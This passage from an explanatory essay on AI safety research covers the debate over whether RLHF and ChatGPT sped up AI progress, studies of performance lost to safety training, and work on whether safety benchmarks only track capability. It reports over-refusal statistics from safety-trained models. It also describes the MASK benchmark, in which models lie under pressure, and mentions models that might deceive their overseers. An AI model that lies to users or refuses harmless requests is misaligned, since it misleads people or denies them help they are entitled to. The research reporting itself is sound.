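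The estimate of total investment may have been too high. Another participant calculated that $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 staff at a single company, even if it spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries. He doubted that four large technology companies could each use that much money so quickly, and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. If total investment was really $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would be a 10% increase, a bigger effect than Christiano had accepted. But by Habryka's method, only $25 billion of the total would depend on products, so ChatGPT would have to account for 40% of that to have added $10 billion. Habryka said that even 40% "wouldn't seem totally crazy".

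Christiano and Habryka then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in investment would bring it one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the additional money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI investment, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as important, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

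| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in AI investment due to ChatGPT | about 2–5%, on Habryka's definition | about $10 billion |
| Delay to powerful AI if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | small | at least half |
| Acceleration from RLHF, through ChatGPT | a small part of 1–4 weeks | at least 4–8 weeks |

The last row follows from the two above it. Christiano separately guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and shortened the path to powerful AI by a few days. He called these figures wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

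The estimates for ChatGPT also depend on when people would otherwise have noticed how good language models had become. Christiano thought they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the surge of interest forward by at most about 15 weeks. For Habryka's estimate to hold, more than half of that head start would have to remain when powerful AI arrives, while a quarter or less would be enough for Christiano's.

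In another forum discussion, two people disagreed about whether releasing a product some months early brings transformative AI forward by the same amount. One called that assumption a big leap. The other replied that the effect should be even larger, because early products attract money and talent, and the resulting AI helps to build more AI. But limits such as how quickly factories can make chips can reduce what extra money and talent achieve, and neither person measured which effect was stronger.

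Data from the following months did not settle the matter. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when he saw how fast it was gaining users. MIT Technology Review reported a $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, which was building the technology into Office and Bing. The sum matches Habryka's figure, but he meant additional investment across the whole industry, and Microsoft might have paid OpenAI as much without ChatGPT. Investment in AI has grown enormously since then, so the boom lasted, but GPT-4 and later models could also have started it. We therefore can't tell from the growth how much of it to credit to ChatGPT.

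Habryka also worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, because he considered them less careful than the leading AI labs and thought their involvement would make regulation harder. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public more willing to support regulation.

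### Would holding RLHF back have led to a bigger jump later?

Christiano had another reason not to regret RLHF. He argued that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, but the models' unused potential, which researchers call an *overhang*, would have kept growing. Once people discovered it, they would have rushed to exploit it, making progress faster and more abrupt.

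Spending can create an overhang too. Christiano would much prefer the first training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If companies are already spending close to $10 billion on a training run, they can't easily multiply that by ten. If they are spending far less and suddenly find that $1 billion is enough, several of them could spend it at once and quickly go further.

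He thinks an abrupt change is worse for safety because most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. Such systems might actually deceive their overseers, for example, while today's researchers have to imagine it. Gradual progress gives researchers more time with these systems. In his view, losing a week in 2018 also did little harm, because so few people were then working to reduce the risk. He concluded that the overhang would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI progress by avoiding RLHF.

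"Most" still leaves some benefit, so by his own account avoiding RLHF would have gained a little time. The argument also assumes that potential builds up at nearly the same rate whether or not people are excited about AI. That is plausible for cheaper chips, which companies buy for many purposes, but less so for larger models and data centres built for AI, which investors fund when they see AI succeed. If ChatGPT attracted $10 billion of investment that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, some of the potential would never have existed without ChatGPT.

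Christiano's expectation about GPT-4 further weakens the overhang argument in this case. If people would have noticed the models' abilities within 15 weeks anyway, little overhang could have built up. With so short a delay, ChatGPT would have caused little acceleration and prevented little of the later jump. The overhang argument would matter more if nobody had developed RLHF for several years, which Christiano considered unlikely.

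One commenter asked why people couldn't decide not to rush once the overhang became visible. The commenter also doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment easier, since reckless developers could use it too. Christiano's case depends on companies being unable or unwilling to hold back at that point. If governments could stop them, extra years before the jump would be worth much more.

He also argued that RLHF makes AI more useful without adding much to the abilities that make it dangerous. He compared avoiding RLHF to keeping taxes unnecessarily painful so that voters will oppose new ones. By contrast, Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the basic problem with superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the power to make dangerous technologies, whether or not it escapes control. On that view, a method that makes AI easier to use for any purpose can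 add to the danger. Nielsen believes that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

### Reinforcement learning after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's success, one researcher wrote in Last Week in AI that its most important lesson was how much carefully collected human feedback improves language models, and suspected that many colleagues had also changed their minds about this. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests an effect that comparing text-davinci-002 and 003 would miss. Even if RLHF did little to make ChatGPT popular, ChatGPT's popularity could have persuaded other companies to invest in RLHF.

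Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning, not just more pleasant to talk to. Irving's team had to build much of the infrastructure for training language models with reinforcement learning. If that work helped later teams train reasoning models sooner, RLHF could have advanced capabilities more than either Christiano or Habryka estimated from ChatGPT.

DeepSeek's experience makes that link uncertain. The company trained R1-Zero with fixed rules, which required neither human comparisons nor a reward model trained on them. Developers who wanted better reasoning would have had reason to try this even if nobody had used RLHF in a chatbot. A later analysis on an effective altruism forum found that reinforcement learning yields surprisingly little for the computing power it takes. Most of the gain comes from teaching a model to use a longer chain of reasoning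 well, so developers have to pay for more computing each time the model answers.

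## Does making a model safer cost performance or add to it?

Christiano and Habryka had to guess how RLHF affected the whole field. Its effect on a single model is easier to measure, because researchers can give the model the same test before and after safety training. Some models lost more than half their score, while others improved slightly.

### What the alignment tax consists of

Most studies look for lower scores on tasks that have nothing to do with safety, such as mathematics or translation. This is the *performance tax*:

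performance tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 mathematics questions correctly, or 80%. After safety training it answers 380, or 76%, so the tax is 4 percentage points. If it had answered 410, the tax would have been −2 points, which is a gain. These figures are unreliable when the test is small. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition that several researchers use as a test, has only 30 questions, so one extra mistake lowers the score by 3.3 percentage points.

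*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises. The tax can therefore never be negative, so its average over many models would be positive even if the gains and losses cancelled out.

Safety training also takes computing power, though not always much. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Safety work can also cause delays that benchmark scores don't measure, because a company has to hire raters, test the model and perhaps retrain it before release.

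A safer model may also refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses every question about fatal doses can't help a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is fatal so as to stay well below it. The same model may still score as well as before on mathematics tests.

### Early language models

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried a very light safety measure. They gave each model a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models significantly worse but noticeably improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a word-prediction test, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes, though changing the format of the questions had a much bigger effect than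 the prompt did.

A model has to process such a prompt every time someone uses the model, which takes computing power and leaves less room for the conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, and on many tests this worked about as well as using the prompt. They warned that more intensive safety measures might still reduce performance.

When Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on several public benchmarks. But raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

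To remedy this, the researchers kept training the model during RLHF on the kind of ordinary text GPT-3 had originally learned from. The table shows the largest model's results when its prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Counting and comparing facts in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
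| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing the most sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without worked examples, the remedy helped less. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, but even raising it to 100 times its usual level on their smallest model didn't recover the losses. Mixing in ordinary text doubled the training time, so OpenAI reduced the performance loss partly by spending more on computing.

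The raters' judgments differed from the benchmark results partly because they covered different tasks. About 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were for the classification and question answering that benchmarks often test. The researchers had also put helpfulness first in training. When someone asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store, it offered several tips. Its high ratings are therefore little evidence of how much performance a model loses when it is taught to refuse.

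Anthropic's researchers did train for refusal in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked some workers to provoke harmful answers, then trained the models to avoid giving them. After training, only the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on language tasks, and only when the prompt included no worked examples. One explanation is that training added little knowledge but helped the models recognise what a question was asking for, which worked examples would also have shown them.

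The researchers warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They suspected that large models forget less of what they know when they learn something new. Large models were also better at balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and vice versa. When trained on both kinds of judgement, larger reward models learned both better.

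### Reasoning models

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards. They used three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1, LIMO and a smaller relative of R1. Other developers had built all three from the same ordinary Qwen model.

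The researchers trained each model on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every harmful question comes with the same short thought and an immediate refusal. In SafeChain, long reasoning comes before each answer. To measure harmfulness, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. They measured reasoning with the AIME, the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, and GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions at PhD level.

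Learning to reason raised s1.1's average accuracy from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also cut accuracy by about 31 points, to 32.5%, which is lower than before the model learned to reason. SafeChain cut harmful answers to 30.8% and accuracy by about 7 points, to 56.3%.

For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only the GPQA scores and the harmful answers.

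| Model | GPQA accuracy before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| R1 relative | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude that, with this order of training, a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable. But after training on SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and still gave slightly more harmful answers than before. The R1 relative lost only about one point, or two questions out of 198. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and the researchers suspect that a model loses less when it learns from text similar to its own.

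SafeChain had reported that its data made models safer and improved some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 of the roughly 40,000 SafeChain examples, all harmful requests, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Two attempts to reduce the tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea that safety training lowers performance because the training text is unfamiliar to the model. Before training a model on safety examples, they had it rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words. If a rewritten passage was too long or commented on the instructions, they used the original.

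They compared this with ordinary training on the same examples, using a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests started at 57.8%. It fell to 18.5% after ordinary training on DirectRefusal and to 48.7% after training on the rewritten examples. The share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with ordinary training and to 96.3% with rewriting.

The 30.2-point gain that the researchers highlight is the difference between the two kinds of training. The model trained with rewriting still scored 9.1 points lower than the original model, and the drop was 13.7 and 15.5 points with two other safety datasets. But rewriting clearly helped in a separate test with 600 examples, where accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all of them rewritten.

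The tax disappeared in one variant, where the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and left the model's own unchanged. After training on rewritten examples, the model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on the reasoning tests, slightly more than it started with. They tried this with only one dataset and one size of model, but the result suggests that the tax comes more from how developers train a model than from the refusals themselves.

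Sun and colleagues train for safety and reasoning at the same time. Training consists of many small changes to a model's parameters. At each step, their method calculates one change that would improve safety (s) and another that would improve reasoning (r). If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

corrected s = s − [min(0, s·r) / |r|²] × r

The product s·r is negative when the changes conflict. For example, in a model with only two parameters, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), then s·r is −1 and the corrected safety change is (0, 2). The correction keeps the part of the safety change that doesn't affect reasoning. It is exact only for infinitely small steps, so some harm to reasoning can still build up over a long training run.

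The researchers tested the method on three models related to R1. Each general score in the table is an average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Parameters | Safety score before | Safety score after | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

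This method did better than five competing methods, which left the 7-billion-parameter model with general scores between 60.0 and 63.5. But Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. The same model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. When they applied the method to the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

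The comparison also favours the method, because the safety training includes practice in mathematics and coding, which may hide a loss in performance. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same practice but no safety training. When the researchers left out the correction but kept the practice, the mathematics score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 and the coding score from 33.7 to 32.5, so the correction seems to help a little.

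### The cost in harmless requests

The accuracy figures for both methods leave out refusals of harmless requests. Xie and colleagues measured those refusals with questions that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The original 7-billion-parameter model answered all of them, but after ordinary training on DirectRefusal it answered about half.

Training on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, but it also cut the share of harmless questions the model answered to about half. After training on all 959 examples in R1-ACT, a dataset that also includes harmless requests, the model still answered 81.2% of the harmless questions. With ten examples, all harmful, it answered only 43.8%. A model can learn to refuse from very few examples, but it needs more to learn when refusing is appropriate.

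Sun and colleagues had the same problem. The scores in the table above appear to come from their 7-billion-parameter model before they added harmless requests to its training. Without those requests, the model wrongly refused 47.7% of the harmless requests in three tests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding them brought this down to 22.3%, but also lowered the average on two safety tests from 99% to 96%. Anyone who looked only at the general scores would think the model had become safe with almost no loss of performance.

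### Why the results differ

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of it. It recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and task performance together, without assuming that safety training must reduce usefulness.

The effect of safety training on performance depends a lot on what researchers count as safety. Following instructions helps on almost any test, so training a model to do it can easily raise scores. Learning to stop thinking and refuse doesn't help in this way, and a model may carry over the habit of thinking briefly to mathematics. People can also disagree about which questions are harmful. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of a harmful question asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which a translator might need to know.

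The order of training matters too. When safety training comes last and uses a narrow set of examples, the model gets no further training in its existing skills. Ouyang and colleagues preserved more of the original performance by mixing in ordinary text, and Sun and colleagues did so by mixing in mathematics and coding. Training for capabilities can also reduce safety, since training s1.1 to reason made it much more likely to answer harmful questions.

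Size reduces the performance lost to safety training but doesn't eliminate the loss. Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model improved, while Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter reasoning models got worse. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the smaller s1.1's scores by an average of 47 points on the three reasoning tests that both sizes took, and the larger one's by 26.

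Some of the variation comes from the testing itself. Huang et al. and Xie et al. both trained the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model on DirectRefusal, with the same number of passes and the same learning rate. Its MATH500 score fell by 42.8 points in the first study and 18.2 in the second. When similar experiments differ this much, a drop of one or two points in a single paper means very little.

### From one model to the whole field

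A drop in one model's performance after safety training doesn't show that safety research slows AI down. Training s1.1 on DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight chips and halved its accuracy, but anyone who wants the original model can still use it. If developers skip the technique because it lowers accuracy, their products aren't affected. If a law required the technique, a company might make up for the loss by building a larger model, and so spend more on capabilities than it had planned.

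A gain on one model also doesn't show that the research speeds up AI. Most of these experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, but the developer could have spent the same effort improving it in some other way. Ouyang and colleagues did test one alternative, training GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly 80% of the time. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was at that time more cost-effective than training larger ones. A company that took this advice might put off building its next large model, or it might earn enough from the better product to build that model sooner.

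## Do safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability?

The experiments in the last section tested the same model before and after safety training. Companies and researchers also compare different models by giving each the same *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. If a new model beats an old one on a safety benchmark, its developers may have made it safer, or it may just be better at answering questions. To see how often the second explanation could be right, *Safetywashing* checked whether more capable models also score higher on safety benchmarks.

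### Turning many test scores into one

The researchers gave every model 12 ordinary capability tests, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then standardised each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a test with widely spread scores would not count more than the others.

They then gave each test a weight and added up each model's weighted scores:

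capabilities score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

The weights come from the *first principal component*, the combination of tests on which the models differ most. Tests that separate strong models from weak ones get larger weights. The choice of weights probably matters little. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the LessWrong post presenting the study (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), adamk suspected that a plain average would give very similar results.

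The last step is to compare the capabilities score with each safety benchmark, using *Spearman's rank correlation*. This looks only at the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows five invented models, with 1 as the best rank.

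| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | Rank on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

On benchmark X, only D and E have changed places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On benchmark Y, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Making a model more capable could raise its score on X, but probably not on Y.

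The study covered 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which had also learned to follow instructions. The capabilities score captured 78.3% of the variation in test results among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models, so one number summarises a model's results fairly well. Among base models, the score's correlation with the computing power used in training was 0.965. The researchers left closed models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis, partly because they couldn't get the probabilities that some tests require.

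### Results for chat models

The researchers judged what counts as a high correlation by looking at the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, whose scores have a correlation of 81.5%. Among the chat models, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. They reversed scores where needed so that a higher score always means a safer model.

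| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises what is morally acceptable in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | picks true answers over common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would be likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answers PhD-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | avoids stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
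| MACHIAVELLI | behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. A company could improve its results on the first four in the table by training a larger model and advertise the improvement as progress on safety. Google, for example, reported results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a measure of safety. Scores on those questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, and BBQ included them only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones.

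A company can't improve its score on the last four just by making its model more capable, so they are harder to misuse in this way. But they don't necessarily measure something separate from capability. Sycophancy has a −66.8% correlation with capability, which is as strong as the usual correlation between two capability tests, but negative. WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to want such tests anyway: GPT-5 knows far more than GPT-2 and may be less safe because it could help design weapons that GPT-2 couldn't.

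The results are also imprecise, though the tables give no margins of error. If the 26 models were independent, a standard approximation would put the true figure between about 60% and 92% for TruthfulQA, and between about −68% and +4% for ambiguous BBQ. Many of the models come from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is larger. Among base models, the figure for ambiguous BBQ was +30.8%.

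How a test is scored can matter just as much. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA instead of choosing from a list, the correlation between truthfulness and capability fell to 32.8%. A weak model can avoid falsehoods by answering "I have no comment". When the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure its *propensities*, meaning how it tends to behave. A model may correctly identify false praise for a novelist's bad book as wrong, and still give that praise when the novelist asks for an opinion. The researchers suggest that this distinction could explain why ETHICS correlates so strongly with capability and the other two don't. But they warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation.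 The part of ETHICS about duties also tests knowledge, yet its correlation with capability was only 38.8% in their own results.

Truthfulness and honesty can differ in a similar way. If a model wrongly believes that Toronto is the capital of Canada and says so, it is honest but not truthful. TruthfulQA can't distinguish the two because it checks answers only against the facts.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that can measure honesty separately from capability. They ask a model a factual question several times in a neutral way and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. They count it as a lie if the model contradicts its belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the 1,500 cases and Grok 2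 in 63%.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest under pressure (−59.9%). The scoring may explain part of the link with dishonesty, since a model without a consistent belief can't be caught lying, and small models are more likely to be unsure. Several of the researchers had also worked on *Safetywashing*, so this isn't independent support for that earlier study. The results do show that a benchmark can measure honesty without rewarding a model for knowing more facts.

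### Two measures of calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *RMS calibration error* measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual success rate. The *Brier score* measures how far each stated probability was from the actual outcome. Lower is better on both, but they can rank models in opposite orders.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Model A is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60 right. Model B is 80% confident in every answer and gets 90 right. A is perfectly calibrated, while B's confidence is off by 10 percentage points. For a model that is always equally confident and gets a share p of its answers right, the Brier score for whether its answers are correct has two parts:

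Brier score = (calibration error)² + p × (1 − p)

A scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and B scores 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. B gets the better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly, even though its confidence matches its accuracy less closely.

The same thing happened with real chat models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With both measures reversed so that higher is better, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model if the model's accuracy stays the same. RMS calibration error is not always independent of accuracy either. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, its correlation with accuracy was 47.9%, above the researchers' own limit for a low correlation.

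### Newer models and agents

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. After removing eight benchmarks with unreliable or nearly uniform results, they checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing ranked models in the same order. Reasoning benchmarks mostly did, but benchmarks for bias or for refusing harmful requests often didn't. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely linked to capability than to each other, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the link was negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

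The study also explains how a bias test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score treats both mistakes alike. That score was more closely linked to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. It is also often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so customers may learn little about bias from a better score.

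More knowledge can also lower a model's safety score. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 based on details such as their race, sex and education. Its score falls if its predictions differ between groups, so a model that knows more about real inequality may do worse.

A test's format can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as well as a shared subject. One multiple-choice refusal test gave results more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of refusal tests with written answers.

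Still, some safety benchmarks clearly measure something besides capability. OR-Bench, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, was much more closely linked to other tests of wrongful refusal than to any capability test. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as happened in the safety-training experiments.

*Agents*, models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, need different tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores when both kinds of record were counted, but only 0.16 when just the safe ones were. For the first nine models they tested, the correlation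 on safe records had been 0.85.

They also found that small samples could create false trade-offs. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random samples of seven from the 18, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

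Wang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a safety benchmark can measure more than capability. They compared AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, with a test of whether models give in to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around their safety training. After they adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores, the correlation between the two tests was 0.72, though with only 19 models the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether models obey harmful requests, so the result isn't evidence about other kinds of safety.

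Even AgentHarm's safety scores partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. This may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, had the best safety score.

### What the correlations leave open

A high correlation doesn't show that safety work makes models more capable. In the LessWrong discussion, shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together even if neither affected the other. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation could become positive. Someone could also deliberately lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training.

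The study's correlations between safety benchmarks and capability partly reflect how developers had trained the models. On the same benchmark of resistance to human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. In reply to shash42, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show cause and effect and might not hold for future models. To find out whether a safety method raises capability, researchers have to test the same model with and without that method.

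A correlation also doesn't show how much scores improve. On MACHIAVELLI, the scores barely differed between models. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that if scores vary little, nobody will advertise the difference as a big advance, even if the scores closely track capability. He suggested reporting the spread of scores alongside the correlation, and adamk agreed that this would be a more natural way to make the point.

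A safety problem can matter even if scores on its benchmark correlate highly with capability. A hospital needs a model to identify dangerous drug combinations, even if every more capable model does this better. adamk and colleagues argue only that such problems will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should concentrate on those that won't. Their argument depends on the problems shrinking fast enough. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% but ten times as many hospitals use the model, the total number of errors doubles.

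A high correlation with capability can even be a sign of success. *The Sweet Lesson*, a later LessWrong post, argues that safety methods should work better as computing power increases. With debate, for example, a longer argument between the AI systems should give people more confidence in the result. In the earlier discussion, adamk likewise hoped for training methods that tie every safety property to capability. A researcher might therefore choose a benchmark because its correlation is low, then look for a method that raises the correlation.

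A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good either, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges. Random scores would have a correlation near zero. R-Judge's main score has a different fault. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

### Were these tests of alignment?

These results are evidence about alignment only if the tests measure it. MT-Bench estimates which answers people would prefer. People tend to prefer answers from smarter models, so better scores don't show that a model would follow its developers' intentions when nobody was checking. *Safetywashing* concludes that preference benchmarks largely measure capability. Someone worried about rare but disastrous failures could accept this and reply that the benchmarks are poor measures of alignment. The researchers partly agree, writing that if such failures persist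 in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

The argument about GPQA has a similar weakness. GPQA's creators wanted questions hard enough for experiments in *scalable oversight*, which aims to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A useful experiment would test whether a non-expert can get the right answer from a model that might mislead them. A model's own GPQA score doesn't measure this. *Safetywashing* argues in reply that much of the research has in practice aimed to raise scores on such questions, and that current evaluations don't separate oversight from capability. This is a fair criticism of how researchers have used GPQA, but it doesn't show that scalable oversight is only capabilities research.

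*Safetywashing* goes further and says research shouldn't be guided by "alignment theory", its term for long chains of abstract reasoning about how AI systems will behave, because such guidance is counterproductive. For most of the safety areas it covers, it lists plausible arguments for and against working on them, then looks at the data. One argument against working on *adversarial robustness*, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it, is that a superintelligence wouldn't fall for simple tricks. An argument for working on it is that optical illusions fool even highly evolved minds. The data supported neither argument in general. Scores on ANLI, a set of language questions that older models got wrong, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks got slightly worse as chat models became more capable.

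This shows that a convincing argument can fail to predict a correlation, but it is a weak test of alignment theory. Hendrycks wrote the arguments on both sides, and the study didn't ask theorists to make predictions before seeing the data. Many of the arguments also concern systems far more capable than any available in 2024. The authors accept that theory can help people foresee problems, and credit it with the idea of *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

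Commenters on the LessWrong post discussed the statistics but not this criticism. Later work by some of the authors counts against it. *Safetywashing* listed the difference between truthfulness and honesty among its "dubious intuitive arguments", but less than a year later, several of the same researchers used that distinction to design MASK.

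## Is it a problem when safety research improves capabilities?

Suppose researchers find that their new safety method also makes a model better at reasoning. Some people think the researchers should have chosen a different project. Others think such side effects are usually too small to influence the choice, and some welcome them because companies will want to use the method. Some also argue that companies would develop a profitable method anyway, so people who want to reduce risk should work on something else.

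### Avoiding the side effect

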